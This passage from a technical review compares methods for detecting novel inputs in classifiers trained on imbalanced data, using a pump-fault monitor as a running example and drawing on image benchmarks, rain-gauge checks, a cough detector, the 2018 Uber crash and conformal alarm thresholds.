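Wang and colleagues' own remedy, PASCL, adds a contrastive loss, which changes the distances between examples in feature space. For an image x from a rare class it is

L_c(x) = −(1/|P|) Σ_{p∈P} log [exp(z(x)·z(p)/T) / Σ_{a∈A} exp(z(x)·z(a)/T)].

Here z is a vector that a small extra network computes from the features, P is the set of other images of the same class, A contains all other rare-class images plus the outliers, and the temperature T controls how sensitive the loss is to differences. Minimising the loss moves x towards its own class and away from everything else in A.

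The loss is "partial" because it leaves out common classes. If it included them, training would concentrate on separating outliers from common classes, which is already easy. It is "asymmetric" because it doesn't pull outliers towards one another. Outliers have nothing in common except being unknown. By default, the half of the classes with the fewest images count as rare.

In a second stage, Wang and colleagues duplicate the network's final layer and its normalisation layers, which rescale activations using averages over the training data. They train the duplicates to classify using only known images, with a correction for class frequency. In use, each image passes through the network twice, once for the novelty score and once for the class label.

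The second stage brings larger gains than the first. PASCL makes a network much better at naming a rare class but only slightly less likely to report one as new. With PASCL, the false alarm rate at 95% detection fell from 34.7% to 33.4% on CIFAR10-LT, from 68.9% to 67.4% on CIFAR100-LT and from 88.2% to 87.5% on ImageNet-LT. Accuracy on the rare classes of ImageNet-LT rose from 20.9% to 36.3%, while accuracy on the common ones hardly changed (54.3% to 54.7%).

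### Giving outliers their own class

Outlier exposure and PASCL both use low confidence as the sign of novelty, but images from rare classes also get low confidence. The alternative is to add an output for outliers. The novelty score then depends on evidence for that output, so a rare-class image classified with low confidence doesn't automatically look new.

*EAT* (Wei, Wang and Zhang, 2023) adds several outlier outputs, three for CIFAR10-LT and 30 for the larger collections, because a single class would have to cover textures, street scenes and every other kind of outlier. The outliers are unlabeled, so at each training step the outlier output with the highest logit becomes the image's label, and similar outliers tend to gather in the same class. The novelty score is the total probability of the outlier outputs, averaged over three classifiers that share one feature extractor.

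EAT also creates rare-class examples. It cuts patches from rare-class images and pastes them onto outliers or common-class images, keeping the rare label. A truck, for example, then appears against many backgrounds, so the network has to rely on the truck itself. The composites get a low weight of 0.05 because the patch sometimes misses the object, which makes the label wrong.

EAT lowered the false alarm rate at 95% detection to 28.8% on CIFAR10-LT and 64.0% on CIFAR100-LT. On ImageNet-LT the rate was 87.6%, no better than PASCL's. The outlier outputs account for most of the gain. With house numbers as the novel images, the rate on CIFAR10-LT was 9.9% for the full method, 14.9% without the pasted images and 47.5% without the outlier outputs.

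Wei and colleagues also tested whether a better classifier would be enough. GLMC, a method designed for accuracy on imbalanced data, reached 54.5% accuracy on CIFAR100-LT but had a false alarm rate of 79.7%. Adding EAT reduced the false alarm rate to 69.3% and the accuracy to 52.3%. Plant operators can't assume that a classifier that recognises bearing failures well will also avoid reporting them as new.

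*Out-of-Distribution Detection in Long-Tailed Recognition with Calibrated Outlier Class Learning* (Miao, Pang and colleagues, 2023) presents COCL, a method that trains a classifier to assign all outliers to a single extra class, K + 1. One additional loss term pulls rare-class images towards a learned centre for their class. Another pushes outliers away from common classes, which addresses the opposite error of classifying novel inputs as common ones.

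After training, COCL corrects the logits f_i for class frequency:

P(i | x) = exp(f_i(x) − a log n_i) / Σ_j exp(f_j(x) − a log n_j).

For a known class, n_i is its share of the training data, and a sets the strength of the correction. On the pump, with a = 1, the bearing logit rises by log 1,000, or about 6.9, which cancels the penalty that made bearing failures look improbable. The normal logit hardly changes.

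The outlier class also needs a value of n, which raises the problem of the missing ν again. Miao and colleagues note that they cannot estimate it without real novel examples, so they set it to 1 because detecting novel inputs matters as much as classifying known ones. The outlier logit therefore stays the same while the bearing logit rises. If they had chosen 0.001, both logits would have risen by 6.9, and the correction would no longer have favoured a bearing failure over "new".

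Miao and colleagues also report the most direct evidence on the error in question, because they tested rare and common classes separately. They fixed the false alarm rate at 5% and counted the novel images that the detector missed, the reverse of what Wang and colleagues did:

| Novel images missed at a 5% false alarm rate | Outlier exposure | Outlier class only | COCL |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10-LT, against rare classes | 72% | 53% | 34% |
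| CIFAR10-LT, against common classes | 21% | 23% | 20% |
| CIFAR100-LT, against rare classes | 92% | 83% | 77% |
| CIFAR100-LT, against common classes | 70% | 68% | 66% |

Almost all the improvement is on rare classes, but detectors still miss many novel inputs. On CIFAR100-LT, a detector that reports only 5% of rare-class images as new misses three-quarters of the novel images.

The correction after training accounts for much of the gain in rare-class accuracy. On CIFAR10-LT, an outlier class alone gave 56.5% accuracy on rare classes, adding the correction raised it to 76.6%, and the full method reached 77.9%. The full method probably lowered accuracy on common classes. Compared with plain outlier exposure, it raised overall accuracy by 8 points and rare-class accuracy by 22, so if half of the ten classes count as rare, accuracy on the other half fell by about 6 points. A pump operator would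 notice such a loss because nearly every window is normal.

### Choosing outliers and temperatures by class

PASCL's contrastive loss uses one temperature for all classes and takes its outliers at random. Feng, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection with Refined Separate Class Learning*, changed both. They keep a single outlier class and add one contrastive loss for rare classes and another for common ones. The temperature for class c in training epoch e (pass e through the data) out of E is

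T_c = T [1 − √(e/E) · √n̂_c],

where n̂_c is the class size after scaling the list of sizes to unit length. With T = 0.1, the temperature for airplanes in CIFAR10-LT falls to about 0.01 by the end of training, while that for trucks only falls to 0.09. A low temperature sharpens the loss, so training pushes outliers hard away from airplanes but pulls the 50 trucks together more gently. Feng and colleagues warn that a very low temperature could blur the differences between rare classes.

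The method draws three times as many outliers as it needs and ranks them by the total probability that the current network gives to rare classes. The top third resemble rare classes, the bottom third resemble common ones, and the middle third resemble neither more than the other. Training uses an equal mixture of the three groups for the first three-quarters of the epochs and only the middle group after that.

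Feng and colleagues' method had a false alarm rate at 95% detection of 27.7% on CIFAR10-LT, 62.9% on CIFAR100-LT and 73.0% on ImageNet-LT. They reran the older methods for comparison, but without EAT's and PASCL's fine-tuning or COCL's correction after training, which makes their lead look larger than it is. EAT's rate on CIFAR10-LT was 33.0% in the rerun and 28.8% as first published, with a spread of 1.2 points between runs, so the published result is nearly level with the new method's.

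On ImageNet-LT, the new method's lead is large over PASCL (86.8% in the rerun) but small over SOFL (74.0%), a 2020 method that also sorts outliers into several classes. The new method's parts also contributed modestly. On CIFAR100-LT, an outlier class alone gave 64.9%, the two contrastive losses without the refinements gave 65.8%, and the complete method gave 62.9%. Unlike COCL's correction, the method improved accuracy on both common and rare classes. Compared with outlier exposure on CIFAR10-LT, accuracy rose from 86.0% to 87.5% on common classes and from 60.9% to 70.4% on rare ones.

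### Using other examples to interpret a rare one

All these methods score each input on its own. Udayangani, Dolatabadi and colleagues (2025), in *Exploiting Inter-Sample Information for Long-tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection*, combine information from similar inputs:

1. Take a network that someone has already trained on a large, separate image collection, and adjust its normalisation layers to the new data.
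2. Compute features for all known training images and outliers, and link each image to its nearest neighbours.
3. Train a second network on this graph. Each of its three layers mixes an image's features with those of its neighbours.
4. Classify the mixed features, using the outlier exposure loss.

Averaging over neighbours reduces noise, which should matter most for classes with few examples. On CIFAR10-LT, using the graph raised accuracy on rare classes from 66.3% to 88.8% but lowered accuracy on common classes from 94.2% to 90.7%. On CIFAR100-LT, accuracy rose from 33.4% to 51.2% on rare classes and fell from 77.9% to 74.8% on common ones.

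The graph depends on good starting features. When Udayangani and colleagues built it on a network trained from scratch on CIFAR10-LT instead of a pretrained one, AUROC fell from 89.8% to 84.3%. Pretraining also makes the rare classes less rare than they appear. The pretrained network had learned from small versions of ImageNet photographs, which include garbage trucks and container ships, so it had already seen many trucks besides the 50 in CIFAR10-LT. For a pump, there is no comparable collection of similar faults to pretrain on unless the manufacturer has built one.

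Scoring new inputs requires a graph of those inputs, which creates a further difficulty in a plant. In the experiments, the test graphs contained known images from balanced test sets, so a truck image could have many other truck images as neighbours. On a real pump, the first window of data from a failing bearing would arrive among thousands of normal ones, and averaging with them would make it look more normal.

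The table gives the AUROC that each paper reports for its own method, and the change in accuracy on ImageNet-LT. The accuracy change is measured against outlier exposure, except for the graph method, which is compared with the same pretrained network fine-tuned without a graph.

| Method | AUROC, CIFAR10-LT | AUROC, CIFAR100-LT | AUROC, ImageNet-LT | Accuracy on common classes | Accuracy on rare classes |
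|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 89.8% | 72.9% | 66.3% | – | – |
| PASCL | 91.0% | 73.3% | 68.0% | +0.4 points | +15.4 points |
| EAT | 92.9% | 75.5% | 69.8% | +5.2 points | +13.2 points |
| COCL | 93.3% | 78.3% | 71.9% | not reported | +20.4 points |
| Refined separate class learning | 93.5% | 76.1% | 78.9% | +2.5 points | +3.4 points |
| Graph of neighbours | 97.4% | 85.1% | 74.8% | −3.2 points | +8.8 points |

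Small differences between rows mean little, since plain outlier exposure has an AUROC on ImageNet-LT of 66.3% in one paper and 68.4% in another. A higher AUROC is always better, but Udayangani and colleagues' table of false alarm rates mixes figures from Wang and colleagues with figures from Miao and colleagues, who define that rate in opposite ways. COCL's published AUROC on CIFAR100-LT contradicts Feng and colleagues' statement that their method beats even the original version of COCL.

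### Whether training outliers resemble real novelties

All five methods assume that the auxiliary outliers are informative about the novelties the network will receive in use. The results on separate groups of novel images suggest that this assumption holds mainly for novelties that look very different from the known classes.

PASCL reduced outlier exposure's false alarm rate on CIFAR10-LT from 16.2% to 12.2% when the novel inputs were house numbers. When they were images from CIFAR100, which contains similar animals and vehicles to CIFAR10 but in different classes, the rate was almost unchanged, at 57.3% compared with 57.0%. COCL shows the same pattern with the datasets swapped, so that CIFAR100-LT is the training set and CIFAR10 supplies the similar novel images. At a 5% false alarm rate, COCL missed 54% of house numbers, compared with 81% for outlier exposure, but both methods missed 94%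 of CIFAR10 images.

Training outliers that closely resemble the test novelties don't guarantee good detection. For ImageNet-LT, Wang and colleagues took the training outliers from 500 classes of a larger version of ImageNet and the novel test images from 1,000 other classes of the same collection. Few plants could find outliers so similar to their future faults. Yet the lowest published false alarm rate under this definition is still 73% at 95% detection. The known classes also come from ImageNet, so the novel images resemble them, and that resemblance seems to matter more than the similarity between the outliers and the novel images.

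A new pump fault is likely to be a near novelty of this kind. An imbalance in the rotating parts changes the vibration, but the pump, motor and pipes are the same. Recordings from fans and compressors would be easy to collect as auxiliary outliers, but the network might mainly learn from them to recognise signals from other machines. Recordings of other pumps would be closer to a new pump fault. Feng and colleagues' results give some reason to choose outliers carefully, since selecting them by their resemblance to known classes lowered the false alarm rate on CIFAR100-LT from 65.8% to 63.3%.

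Closer outliers also bring a particular risk for rare faults. An unlabelled collection may contain examples of known classes, and training teaches the network to report all of them as new. The researchers who prepared the TinyImages outliers removed overlaps with CIFAR, but a plant that gathers unlabelled recordings from other pumps will probably include some failing bearings. If 1% of 3,000 such windows show a failing bearing, the network trains on thirty examples of the fault as new, as many as it has with the correct label.

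## Keeping new cases from being filed under common classes

Some changes that protect rare faults, such as a wider boundary around bearing failures, also make the monitor more likely to assign novel cases to known classes, an error called absorption. On the pump, it most often assigns them to normal running. Absorption can result from the class frequencies, the features the network has learned, or a signal that looks ordinary even though something is wrong.

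### When class frequency decides the label

Suppose the pump monitor uses two vibration features. Normal windows and bearing failures have the same width σ on both, and their centres lie 10σ apart along the first feature. A classifier that knows only these two classes calculates

P(normal | x) = 0.999 · p_normal(x) / [0.999 · p_normal(x) + 0.001 · p_bearing(x)].

For a window equally far from both centres, the two densities are equal and cancel. The probability of "normal" is then 0.999, the share of normal windows in the training data. It stays at 0.999 whether the window is 5σ or 50σ from the two centres, because no value of the second feature favours either class. A new fault that changes only the second feature could therefore be extreme and still be confidently classified as "normal".

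If engineers remove the class frequencies from the formula, the same window gets a probability of 50%, which an MSP monitor would flag. But this helps only within 0.22σ of the midline between the centres, where the top probability is below 90%. A window 1σ to the normal side of the midline is still "normal" with a probability of 99.995%, however far out it lies on the second feature.

Class frequencies matter more when the known classes are close together. They move the boundary between the classes towards the bearing failures by 0.69σ when the centres are 10σ apart, and by 1.73σ when the centres are 4σ apart. The larger shift puts the boundary within 0.27σ of the bearing centre, so a new fault that closely resembles a bearing failure can be classified as "normal". Corrections for class frequency, such as the one in COCL, reduce this effect. They don't help with a window far from both classes,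 which needs a separate novelty score or an outlier class. A distance score would flag the window at 50σ immediately if the monitor has a feature that the new fault changes.

### Features that respond to what is familiar

Learned features may not change in that way. *The Familiarity Hypothesis* (Dietterich and Guyer, 2022) proposes that image classifiers detect novel objects mainly by the absence of familiar features. The logit of class k is a weighted sum of the features, Σ_j w_kj z_j. Training produces features that are active when a useful pattern, such as a wheel or a wing, appears in the image, but it does not create features for patterns absent from the training images. A novel object usually contains fewer of the learned patterns, so fewer features are active and the largest logit falls.

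If this is right, an input that keeps all the familiar patterns and adds a new one will look familiar. Dietterich and Guyer describe a photograph of a known object next to a novel one. The known object activates its usual features, so the maximum logit stays high and the detector misses the novel object. Some machine faults may have the same structure. A slight imbalance in the pump's rotor might add a peak to the vibration spectrum and leave the rest unchanged.

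Vaze and colleagues trained a network on six of the ten classes in CIFAR-10 and found that images of the other four produced feature vectors with much smaller norms, or lengths. Dietterich and Guyer repeated this kind of split and counted active features. At a threshold of 1, an image from a known class had about ten active features, and an image from a novel class had about six.

However, unknown images do not always have smaller norms. Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025) note in *COSTARR* that an earlier novelty score, PostMax, relies on unknown images having larger norms than known ones. They see no consistent pattern in either direction, since norms also differ between known classes.

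A second experiment tested whether the missing features belong to the object or to the background. Dietterich and Guyer trained a classifier on eight kinds of object, including dogs, boats and trains, and kept seven others, including cats, buses and sofas, as novel classes. The test photographs came from PASCAL VOC, a collection that includes the outline of each object. The experiment had three steps:

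1. Blur the object in each photograph of a known class and leave the background sharp.
2. Compare the features of the sharp and blurred versions. A feature whose activation falls must depend at least partly on the object.
3. For each novel photograph, compare every feature's contribution to the largest logit with its average contribution in known photographs of that class.

In the novel photograph with the lowest maximum logit, the contributions totaled about 7.5 less than the class average. Features that normally respond to the object and raise the logit accounted for 6.2 of this shortfall. Across all 857 novel photographs, the same type of feature accounted for nearly all the variation in the novelty score. In the photographs that looked least novel, these features contributed more than they did in an average photograph of the known class, so the score gave no basis for rejecting those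 photographs.

The result supports the hypothesis for maximum logit, but that detector was weak, with an AUROC of 67%. When Dietterich and Guyer replaced the photographs of known objects with blurred versions, the AUROC fell to 54%, close to chance. Hiding part of a known object therefore makes it look new to the detector, which causes a false alarm in a monitor. This error has the same cause as absorption, because the score measures only how much of the familiar pattern is visible.

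Dietterich and Guyer also predicted that maximum logit would beat the Mahalanobis score, because the logit of a class uses only the features relevant to that class. In their tests, maximum logit had an AUROC of 88% against 60% for the Mahalanobis score on CIFAR-10, and 82% against 63% on the easier of two ImageNet tests. But the Mahalanobis score did better on the industrial sorting machine that Krumpl and colleagues used, so the prediction doesn't hold in general.

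Their third prediction suggests a remedy. If detection depends on familiar features, a network with more specific features should be better at detecting when some are missing. They treated ten classes of CIFAR-100 as known and ten as novel, then trained one network on the known classes alone and another on the known classes plus the remaining 80. The second network's AUROC was 88.6%, compared with 75.7% for the first, even though the score used only the logits of the ten known classes. For the pump, this supports training on labelled faults from other machines, including faults the pump will never have.

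### New classes that resemble known ones

The familiarity hypothesis implies that novel inputs are hardest to detect when they share most of their features with a known class. Lang, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues, in *From Coarse to Fine-Grained Open-Set Recognition*, tested this with photographs of wild species, using the biological family tree to measure similarity. They trained networks on either 745 bird species or 1,501 insect species, then showed them other species at seven distances from the training species. The closest belong to the same genus as a training species, and the farthest are plants or fungi.

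At the shortest distance, maximum logit had an AUROC of only 68.0% for birds and 75.3% for insects. Detection generally improved with distance but worsened again for plants and fungi. Lang and colleagues suggest that plants often appeared in the background of the training photographs, which would have exposed the network to them.

They call the problem at short distances the "familiarity trap", in which the network mistakes a novel species for a similar known one with high confidence. They present the high confidence as an intuition. They measured how well the scores of known and novel species separate, which doesn't show how confident the network was.

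Changing the score doesn't solve this. With groups of five networks trained on the birds, maximum logit reached 70.1%, disagreement between the networks 67.0% and the nearest-neighbour score 64.1%. The nearest-neighbour score did much better than maximum logit on the sorting machine, but many of the novel objects there were very different from the products.

Lang and colleagues also changed the training to penalise features that reveal an animal's genus, family or order, so that the network relies on details specific to each species. The AUROC for a single network rose from 68.0% to 69.9% for birds and from 75.3% to 76.6% for insects. Rewarding these features instead gave 69.3% and 76.6%, so the choice between penalty and reward hardly mattered for novelties this close to the known species. The penalty also made distant novelties harder to detect. Plant operators who expect new faults to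 resemble old ones therefore can't rely on any of these scores alone.

### Faults that leave an ordinary reading

Better features cannot help if the signal is the same with and without the fault. Tematelewo (2024), in *Integrated Novelty Detection Systems*, studied rain gauges blocked by dust or debris, which report zero because no water gets in. In most places zero is also the most common correct reading, so a density estimate fitted to one gauge's daily readings gives a blocked gauge the lowest possible novelty score. Blockage is a well-known fault, but a fault that nobody had seen before could also go undetected if it produced an ordinary reading.

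One zero from one gauge contains almost no information about blockage. The same zero is suspicious if it rained at the gauges nearby. The simplest of the four methods that Tematelewo compared works as follows:

1. Each day, take the median rainfall at the neighbouring gauges, leaving out any that did not report.
2. If the median is above a small minimum and the gauge being checked reports zero, add one to a counter.
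3. If the gauge reports rain, reset the counter. If the neighbours are dry, leave it unchanged.
4. Report the gauge as blocked when the counter reaches a chosen limit.

The counter ignores dry days because a zero on a dry day is very weak evidence of a blockage. Suppose one gauge in twenty is blocked, and a working gauge reads zero on 30% of the days when its neighbours report rain. If the days are independent, three such zeros in a row raise the probability of a blockage from 5% to 66%, and five raise it to 96%. On a dry day, a working gauge would read zero perhaps 99% of the time, so another zero raises the odds of a blockage by only 1%. Real days are not fully independent, since a working gauge in the lee of a hill could stay dry through several storms that reach its neighbours.

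The other three methods predict the rainfall at a gauge from the other gauges, using a distance-weighted average, a joint Gaussian distribution or a pair of regression models. Tematelewo tested all four on records from 81 stations in Oklahoma and 23 in Kenya, and simulated blockages by replacing readings with zeros. With 5% of the gauges blocked, the regression method could find 95% of the blockages while at most one in five of its reports was false. It took an average of 10 days to detect a blockage in Oklahoma and 20 in Kenya.

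Radar and satellite estimates of rainfall can also reveal a blocked gauge. The Oklahoma network uses radar for this purpose, but sub-Saharan Africa lacks weather radars. All these checks rely on evidence from outside the gauge.

### A cough detector and a test car

Two real systems show how these causes combine. In *SECURE-AI*, Solkhan, Xiang and colleagues (2026) examined an existing classifier that labels sound recordings as "cough" or "not cough". They used Coswara, a public collection of 24,322 recordings that people made on their own devices. Coughs make up 22% of the recordings. The classifier found 83% of the coughs, but only about half of its cough reports were correct.

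According to Solkhan and colleagues, unfamiliar sounds made up over 40% of all cough reports. This figure is rough, because they don't define "unfamiliar" and they also say these sounds outnumbered the true coughs, which is impossible if 50.6% of the reports were correct. The type of error is clearer, since 61% of the 186 false reports that one person checked by ear were speech, mostly people saying letters or counting. Short bursts of speech apparently have enough in common with coughs to activate the same features. Class frequency is an unlikely cause, since a bias towards the more common class would have produced missed coughs instead.

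Confidence didn't help find these errors. Solkhan and colleagues ran each recording through the network 20 times with random parts switched off, a technique called Monte Carlo dropout, and calculated how uncertain the combined prediction was. Uncertainty was lower for wrong predictions than for correct ones. When they kept only the half of the recordings with the lowest uncertainty, accuracy fell from 78.2% to 60.4%.

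A distance in feature space worked better. The researchers measured how far each reported cough was from the average of correctly detected coughs in a separate half of the data, and this distance separated false reports from true ones with an AUROC of 86%. A threshold that kept 90% of the true coughs removed 65% of the false reports, but they chose it using the test labels, which a deployed system wouldn't have. The distance also works more like a second cough classifier than a general novelty score. Among recordings that the first classifier had labelled "not cough", a short distance identified missed coughs with an AUROC of 82%.

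The second system was a test car that Uber operated in Tempe, Arizona. On the evening of March 18, 2018, it struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, a 49-year-old woman who was crossing a road outside a crosswalk. This account comes from *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

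The car's sensors had detected her in time to act. Radar first registered her about 5.6 seconds before the impact, according to NTSB findings reported by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019). The software then switched its label for her between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object (Streetsblog USA, 2019). With each change, it failed to predict that she would cross the car's lane. It recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before the impact, according to Smart Cities Dive.

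The NTSB found that the self-driving car's system design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". Pedestrians were a familiar class, but this one was in a place the design did not account for, so the software assigned several wrong labels. It also used the label "unknown", but that did not prevent the crash. This label protects people only if engineers have also decided what the car should do when it appears, such as slowing down.

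The changing labels were a warning that at least one of them was wrong, since an object on the road doesn't turn from a vehicle into a bicycle within seconds. A monitor could count label changes for each tracked object and raise an alarm without any novelty score. It would miss an object that the software gave the same wrong label throughout, and it would raise false alarms when a distant object came into clearer view.

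The labels were only part of what went wrong. The NTSB listed Uber's risk assessment, its oversight of the people in the cars and its safety culture among the contributing factors. The safety driver was watching a video on a mobile device, according to Fortune (2019). Uber told the NTSB that its revised software would have identified Herzberg and started braking more than four seconds before the original impact, but this is the company's own claim about a case it already knew.

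### Using what the final layer ignores

The familiarity hypothesis leaves open where the evidence of novelty is lost. It may never enter the features, or it may be in the features but have little effect on the logits. Rabinowitz and colleagues argue for the second possibility, which they call the attenuation hypothesis. Each class's logit has near-zero weights on many features, because those features matter only for other classes. If an unknown input has unusual values in those features, the logit hardly changes.

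Their score, COSTARR, combines the features before and after weighting. Let m be the class with the largest logit, h the feature vector, w_m the weights of that class, and h ⊙ w_m the vector in which each feature is multiplied by its weight. Engineers join h and h ⊙ w_m into one long vector C_m and average it over the correctly classified training examples of the class to get μ_m. The score for a new input is

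S(x) = λ_m(x) · ½ [1 + cos(C_m(x), μ_m)],

where cos is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors and λ_m is the largest logit, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. A high S means that the input looks known, so the novelty score is −S.

Suppose the pump network has three features. The average normal window has the values (3, 2, 0), and the class "normal" has the weights (1, 1, 0). A new fault produces (3, 2, 4). The logit for "normal" is 5 in both cases because the third feature has no weight. But the cosine drops from 1 to 0.79, and the factor in the formula drops from 1 to 0.89. This gives the monitor some evidence of the fault, although the third feature still has no effect on half of the long vector.

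Rabinowitz and colleagues report that, for one ImageNet class, the known images had an average maximum logit of 9.0, and the unknown images that the network assigned to the class most confidently averaged 8.1. The two groups' average COSTARR scores were proportionally much further apart, at 0.65 and 0.37.

The improvement is smaller when measured over whole datasets. The researchers set each threshold on separate data, then measured accuracy on a mixture of known and unknown images, using five networks trained on ImageNet. With unknown images from NINCO, a collection designed to contain no ImageNet classes, COSTARR was the most accurate of six scores on every network, leading the next best by 0.1 to 3.1 percentage points.

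A comparison by Rabinowitz and colleagues moderately supports the hypothesis. On three of the networks, they tested the full score against a version that used only the unweighted features. The full score was better by 0.3 to 1.8 points on NINCO, on a measure that combines correct classification of known images with rejection of unknown ones. Most of the useful evidence thus seems to be in the features themselves, which is the assumption behind earlier distance scores.

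COSTARR adds almost no computation and works on an existing classifier, but it has two weaknesses for rare faults. It needs a reliable mean for each class, which thirty bearing failures may not provide. It also compares each input only with the mean of the class that has the largest logit. If the classifier labels a bearing failure as normal running, COSTARR compares the window with the normal mean and is likely to report it as new. Rabinowitz and colleagues consider such rejections potentially useful because the label was wrong anyway, and on the pump, a "new" alarm for a known fault is better than no alarm.

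### Scoring what the network leaves unexplained

COSTARR can't use a pattern that never reaches the features. Sivaprasad and Fritz (2023), in *Don't Miss Out on Novelty*, look for such patterns in the input itself. They use a B-cos network, a type of neural network whose whole calculation for a given input x reduces to a single set of weights θ(x), one for each part of the input. These weights show which parts of the image contributed to the output. The novelty score is

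G(x) = 1 − cos(θ(x), x).

G is small when the weights line up with the image, meaning the network has used most of the image, and larger when a large part of the image had no influence on the output. Sivaprasad and Fritz add G to a familiarity score, which is the sum of the distances to the two nearest normal training examples.

On photographs of factory products with small defects, the combined score had an AUROC of 89.3%, compared with 87.9% for the strongest earlier method designed for new kinds of object. A method designed for small defects reached 99.1% on these photographs but only 67.2% on a test with similar-looking objects, where the combined score reached 91.1%. The combined score is therefore more consistent across the two kinds of novelty, though it is not the best at both.

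Sivaprasad and Fritz also report about 40% fewer errors on three test collections after adding G. This figure is hard to interpret because they chose each class's best threshold using the test labels, and because they call the errors false positives in some places and false negatives in others.

The method also has practical limits. Engineers must build the classifier as a B-cos network from the start. They must also choose the layer at which to calculate G, which requires some idea of what the novelty will look like. Sivaprasad and Fritz used the raw image for small defects and later layers for unfamiliar objects. An unexplained part of the input also isn't always a fault. On the pump, vibration from a compressor in the next room could raise G as much as an imbalance would.

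### Cross-checks from independent evidence

A cross-check compares the monitor's output with evidence from another source, as the rain networks do. For the pump, that evidence could come from the motor current, the water flow, the casing temperature or a second pump on the same line. If the vibration looks normal but the motor draws more current than before for the same flow, something has changed. The cross-check keeps the system from relying on the vibration classifier alone, though it doesn't identify the fault.

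The benefit of combining two monitors depends on whether they fail for different reasons. If each misses 20% of novel faults and their misses are independent, both miss only 4%. But if half of each monitor's misses are faults that neither can detect, both miss at least 10%, whatever their thresholds. False alarms also add up, so two monitors that each raise a false alarm on 1% of windows can together raise one on up to 2%.

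Several networks trained on the same recordings are therefore a poor cross-check. They are likely to learn similar features and overlook the same patterns, so Dietterich and Guyer expect only modest gains from measuring disagreement between them. This fits the bird results, where disagreement between five networks was a worse signal than their average maximum logit, and the cough results, where repeated runs of the classifier gave the same wrong answer with little variation.

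Even physically separate sensors can fail together. A dust storm can block a whole group of rain gauges, and when more than half of a gauge's neighbours read zero, the median rule counts the day as dry. In Tematelewo's Kenyan tests, at least one method kept both missed blockages and false reports within the limits for groups of up to five blocked gauges in the interior of the network. At the edge, no method did so once three neighbouring gauges had failed.

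Missing data also limits the regression method, which needs a reading from every chosen neighbour. On a typical day, more than half of its models in the African network can't run because a neighbour has not reported. Tematelewo also developed methods that assess all the gauges jointly instead of one at a time, and reports that two of them detect groups of blocked gauges better. These methods still need some working gauges close enough to receive the same rain.

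## Setting the alarm rule

To turn a novelty score into an alarm, engineers choose a threshold τ above which the monitor reports an input as new. They usually keep some recordings of known conditions out of training and compute their scores. For a false alarm rate of at most α, they sort the n held-out scores in ascending order and set τ to the score with rank ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. *Conformal Prediction Meets Long-tail Classification* (2025) uses this rule as its baseline for conformal prediction, a family of methods that derive guaranteed error rates from the scores of any model.

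With 1,000 held-out windows and α = 1%, the threshold is the 991st-smallest score. A new window from the same distribution has a 10 in 1,001 chance of scoring above it, by the same ranking argument as for the largest distance in OpenMax. The expected false alarm rate is therefore just under 1%, whatever the shape of the distribution.

### A quantile of ten scores

This threshold is a quantile, a value that a chosen share of the scores stays below, and a rare fault has too few scores to define one. With ten held-out bearing failures and α = 5%, the threshold would be the 11th-smallest of ten scores, which doesn't exist. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (Ding, Fermanian and Salmon, 2025) sets the threshold of such a class to infinity, because no finite value would carry the guarantee. The bearing class then accepts every window. Protecting the rare fault this way leads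 to complete absorption, because a monitor that reports a window as new only when every known class rejects it would never report one.

With n held-out examples of a class, the lowest false alarm rate that the rule can guarantee for that class is 1/(n + 1), with the threshold at the largest held-out score. This rate is an average over all the sets of examples that engineers might have held out. For one particular set, the actual rate exceeds r with probability (1 − r)ⁿ, because this happens only when all n scores fall below the top fraction r of the distribution.

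| Held-out examples | Lowest rate the rule can guarantee | Actual rate in the middle 90% of sets |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.1% | 0.5% to 26% |
| 30 | 3.2% | 0.2% to 9.5% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 0.05% to 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.005% to 0.3% |

Holding out ten of the pump's thirty bearing failures also leaves only twenty for training.

If engineers instead pool the held-out windows of all classes and set one threshold, they limit only the overall false alarm rate, which hardly changes when the monitor rejects bearing failures.

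Ding and colleagues propose two compromises for classifiers that return a set of possible labels instead of one. Both are meant to give high coverage, the share of cases in which the set contains the true label. Their basic score for a label is one minus its softmax probability, and the set contains every label whose score is below the threshold.

The simpler compromise takes a weighted average of the class threshold and the pooled one, replacing an infinite class threshold with 1, the highest possible score. Suppose the pooled threshold is 0.3, so a label needs a probability of at least 70%. If the class threshold for bearing failure is infinite, equal weights give a threshold of 0.65, and a probability of 35% is enough. The guaranteed overall coverage falls from 1 − α to 1 − 2α, although it stayed close to 1 − α in the reported experiments.

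The alternative is to divide each label's probability by the label's share of the training data. If a window has a 2% probability of being a bearing failure and bearing failures make up 0.1% of the data, the ratio is 20. For "normal", with a probability of 98% and a share of 99.9%, the ratio is only 0.98. Ding and colleagues prove that a threshold on this ratio gives the best average coverage across classes for a given average set size, provided the probabilities are correct. Neither compromise helps with novel cases, because both assume that the true label is among the known ones.

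### Conformal p-values

A conformal p-value contains the same information as the threshold but also shows how extreme a window is:

p(x) = (1 + number of held-out scores that are at least s(x)) / (n + 1).

If four of 1,000 held-out normal windows score at least as high as an incoming window, the incoming window's p-value is (4 + 1)/(1,000 + 1), or about 0.5%. Reporting every window with p ≤ 1% as novel gives a false alarm rate of at most 1% on average.

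The guarantee holds on average over many calibration sets (the held-out examples that fix the threshold), so it may not hold for a plant that has only one. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) reports experiments in which the guarantee failed systematically for a large fraction of users, those with an "unlucky" calibration set. With 1,000 held-out windows and a target of 1%, the actual false-alarm rate is usually between 0.5% and 1.6%, and it stays the same for as long as the plant uses that set.

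The paper addresses this with a more conservative p-value, whose guarantee holds, with high probability, for the particular calibration set in use. This p-value also makes it simpler to run many tests at once. Ordinary conformal p-values depend on one another because they share a calibration set, so an unlucky set affects all of a plant's alarms together.

### Estimating how often faults are new

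A small p-value means a window looks unlike the recorded ones, but it doesn't give the chance that a new kind of fault will occur, which is the share ν in Bayes' rule. The Good–Turing estimator, which I. J. Good published in 1953 for counts of animal species, can estimate that chance from labelled records alone.

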